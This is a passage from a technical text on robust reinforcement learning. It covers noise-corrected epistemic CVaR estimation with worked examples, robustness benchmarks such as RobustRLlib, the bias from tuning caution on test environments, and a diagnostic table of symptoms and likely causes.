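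As with EPOpt's single episodes, unlucky runs can put a good model in the worst fraction, so the first estimate is usually too pessimistic. Let $\tau^2$ again be the variance of the expected return across models, and $\sigma^2$ the average noise variance of one episode. The noise averages zero in every model, so the variances add, and the mean return $m_i$ of $R$ episodes has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(m_i)=\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{R}.$$

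The correction subtracts the estimated noise. With $S^2$ the observed variance of the $K$ means and $\bar s^2$ the average variance within models,

$$\hat\tau^2=S^2-\frac{\bar s^2}{R}.$$

Suppose 200 models are run for ten episodes each, and the models' mean returns average 100 with a standard deviation of 12. Returns within a model have a standard deviation of 30. Episode noise accounts for 900/10 = 90 of the observed variance of 144, which leaves 54 for differences between models, a standard deviation of 7.3. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the normal formula's multiplier is 2.06, so the epistemic CVaR is 75.2 before correcting for noise and 84.8 after. An operator who requires at least 80 would wrongly reject the policy based on the uncorrected value.

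If the means are not normally distributed, the tester can multiply each model's distance from the overall mean by 7.3/12 = 0.61 and then average the worst 5% of the adjusted values. This is approximate because it assumes that noise widens the distribution without changing its shape. If $\hat\tau^2$ is negative, the test cannot distinguish differences between the models from noise and needs more episodes. The correction also assumes that the noise is independent across models. If every model uses the same random seeds, the means share part of their error, and the subtraction removes too much.

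Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, worked out the bias without assuming normal returns. In terms of returns, it is approximately

$$-\frac{f(v)\,\sigma^2(v)}{2\alpha R},$$

where $v$ is the VaR of the expected returns, $f(v)$ is their density there, and $\sigma^2(v)$ is the noise variance in models near that threshold. The final equation in their working paper drops the factor $1/\alpha$, which would make the bias look 20 times too small at level 0.05. Zhu and colleagues keep it.

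Gordy and Juneja also propose a jackknife, a correction that compares estimates from different amounts of data. Halving $R$ roughly doubles the bias, so a simple version doubles the full estimate and subtracts the estimate from half the episodes, which removes most of the bias. In the example, five episodes per model would give a CVaR of 68.4 and ten give 75.2, so the corrected estimate is 2 × 75.2 − 68.4 = 82.0.

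### How few models reach the tail

At level 0.05, only the worst ten of 200 models determine the CVaR, or the worst one of 20. If the means are normal, the standard error of the estimated CVaR is about $2.5\,S/\sqrt K$, which is 2.1 in the example before the correction. Estimating the CVaR as precisely as the overall mean therefore takes about six times as many models. The normal formula uses all the models, so it needs only about half as many as averaging the worst ones does for the same precision, but it can be badly wrong when the returns are skewed.

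For a fixed total number of episodes, the tester has to choose between sampling more models and running more episodes in each. Increasing the number of models, $K$, reduces the variance of the estimate, which falls as $1/K$. Increasing the number of episodes per model, $R$, reduces the bias, whose square falls as $1/R^2$. Gordy and Juneja conclude that $K$ should grow with the square of $R$, so most of any extra computation should go into more models.

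Zhu and colleagues calculated the best way to split episodes across models for an example in which return noise and model uncertainty have the same standard deviation, again at level 0.05. With 10,000 episodes, the best split is about 820 models with a dozen episodes each. The estimate is then within 0.25 standard deviations of the truth about 95% of the time, where the true margin is 2.06. With a million episodes, the best split is about 17,800 models with 56 episodes each, and the error shrinks to 0.05. Noisier returns need more episodes per model. They also suggest giving extra episodes to models near the cutoff when estimating a VaR, because noise can easily put those models on the wrong side of it.

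### Benchmarks for robust reinforcement learning

Robustness benchmarks mostly use shift tests. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks in which a tester can disturb the agent's observations, rewards, actions or environment. The disturbances include random noise, deliberate attacks, and changes to the robot's body or its surroundings. In one experiment, false observations chosen by a language model lowered PPO's performance more than random noise from the same range.

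The benchmark separates disturbances present during training from those that appear only afterwards. Standard algorithms got worse quickly as the noise increased, especially when they had not trained with it. OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, lost much of its performance when gravity and wind varied. But Gu and colleagues compared robust methods with the disturbances present during training, so their comparison shows how well those methods learn under disturbance, not how well they handle disturbances that first appear after training.

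Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a true shift test in *RobustRLlib*. By default, they train each policy, freeze it, and run it under changed conditions. Their main comparison covers 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms under 220 changes, with five training runs per algorithm and 20 episodes per condition. For three walking robots, they scale gravity, body shape and motor strength by 10% to 40% in either direction. Scores run from about 0 for a random policy to about 100 for an expert or another reference.

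The robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the most severe, while the scores of both groups fell. Part of this lead comes from the standard algorithm on which each robust method builds:

| Type of robust method | Lead over the average standard algorithm | Lead over its own base algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Learns by interaction, with a changed learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 |
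| Learns by interaction, in varied environments | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Learns from a fixed dataset, with a generative model | 9.8 | 2.5 |

Even the right-hand column may overstate the performance of some methods, because two of the three methods in the first row trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for their base algorithm, PPO. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original experiments had it.

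The type of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. ATLA-SA, which was built to withstand false observations, also led when the disturbance affected the actions. Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics during training, led on both changed physics and delays. It had trained on changes of only 10% but still led when motors lost 20% of their strength, although Foffano and colleagues warn that it can fall short outside its training range. The mildest level of the main comparison is at the edge of that range, so it hardly tests domain randomisation under shift.

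Changes that a simulator leaves out can affect a policy more than changes in the physics it models. Chen and colleagues tested a camera-based robot policy on inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The policy kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest blur. Combined shifts were worse than any single shift, and they reduced even the best online and offline methods to less than half of their normal scores. Varying one factor at a time will therefore overestimate robustness.

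"Robust" in a paper's title often means only that the method loses less performance than its competitors. The method in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) degraded less than two alternatives but still lost 42.1% of its performance under the mildest changes to the robot's body.

None of these results directly compares the CVaR objectives. The main scores in *RobustRLlib* are averages over conditions, which can hide disastrous results in a few of them. To judge a CVaR policy, a tester would need to see the results for each condition and look at the worst ones.

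### Tuning caution on the test environment

Published comparisons often try several levels of caution and keep the one that does best in the test environment, as *One Risk to Rule Them All* does. An operator with a new robot cannot do this without risking the failures that the method should prevent.

Gu and colleagues complain that test environments can be "narrow or over-fitted to the proposed algorithms". A shared benchmark does not remove the problem, because an algorithm's settings can still differ by task. In *RobustRLlib*, MOPO's uncertainty penalty has a weight of 37.28 for Hopper and 1 for Walker. RAMBO's adversary, which is supposed to make it robust, has a weight of zero on Walker and is therefore switched off. Such specific settings suggest that someone tuned them on these tasks or very similar ones.

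Tuning also makes a method look better than it is, because of noise. Suppose five levels of caution are equally good and the tester runs 20 episodes with each. If returns have a standard deviation of 30, each average has a standard error of 6.7, and the best of the five will look about 7.8 points better than it is, on average. A risk-neutral competitor with only one setting has no such bias. Running more episodes reduces the bias, but it does not help if the chosen level happens to suit one particular shift. In Wang and Zhou's ice game, for example, the best level depended on how dangerous the holes were.

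The best remedy is to set the CVaR level before the test, based on how much harm the operator can accept. If the level needs tuning, the tester can use posterior draws, or shifts of a different kind from those in the final test. For example, the tester could tune on changes in friction and test on changes in mass and delays. Every method compared, including a risk-neutral policy trained on the same models, should get the same number of tuning runs. Reporting results at every level tried, not just the best one, shows whether an advantage depends on a lucky choice of level.

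### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Good results on posterior draws, but failure outside them | The posterior is too narrow or lacks the effect that changed | Coverage on held-out data; add the missing effect |
| Caution does not relax with more data | The objective is responding to noise, or the new data never reach the doubtful states | Recompute without caution about noise; count observations per state and action |
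| Caution fades early, but the policy still fails in some plausible models | Noise hides model doubt in a pooled CVaR, or the simulator redraws the model at every step | Compute the epistemic CVaR with each model held fixed |
| Changing $\alpha$ has no effect | The ensemble has too few members, or the planner applies return CVaR to a deterministic model | Compare the number of members with $1/\alpha$; look for variation between models |
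| The estimated epistemic CVaR rises with more episodes per model | Noise is inflating the spread of the means | Subtract the noise variance |
| The tail is good in the training models but poor in new posterior draws | The policy has adapted to the particular models used in training | Train on more models and redraw them often |
| The planner's own value is well above the simulated CVaR | The planning recursion is flawed, or a nested value understates a persistent error | Rely on simulations of the finished policy |
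| The average return improves even without a shift | The method also produced better training data | Compare with a risk-neutral policy trained on the same data |
| The agent refuses almost every uncertain action | Margins add up at every step, or two strict levels combine | Compute the static value; relax one level at a time |
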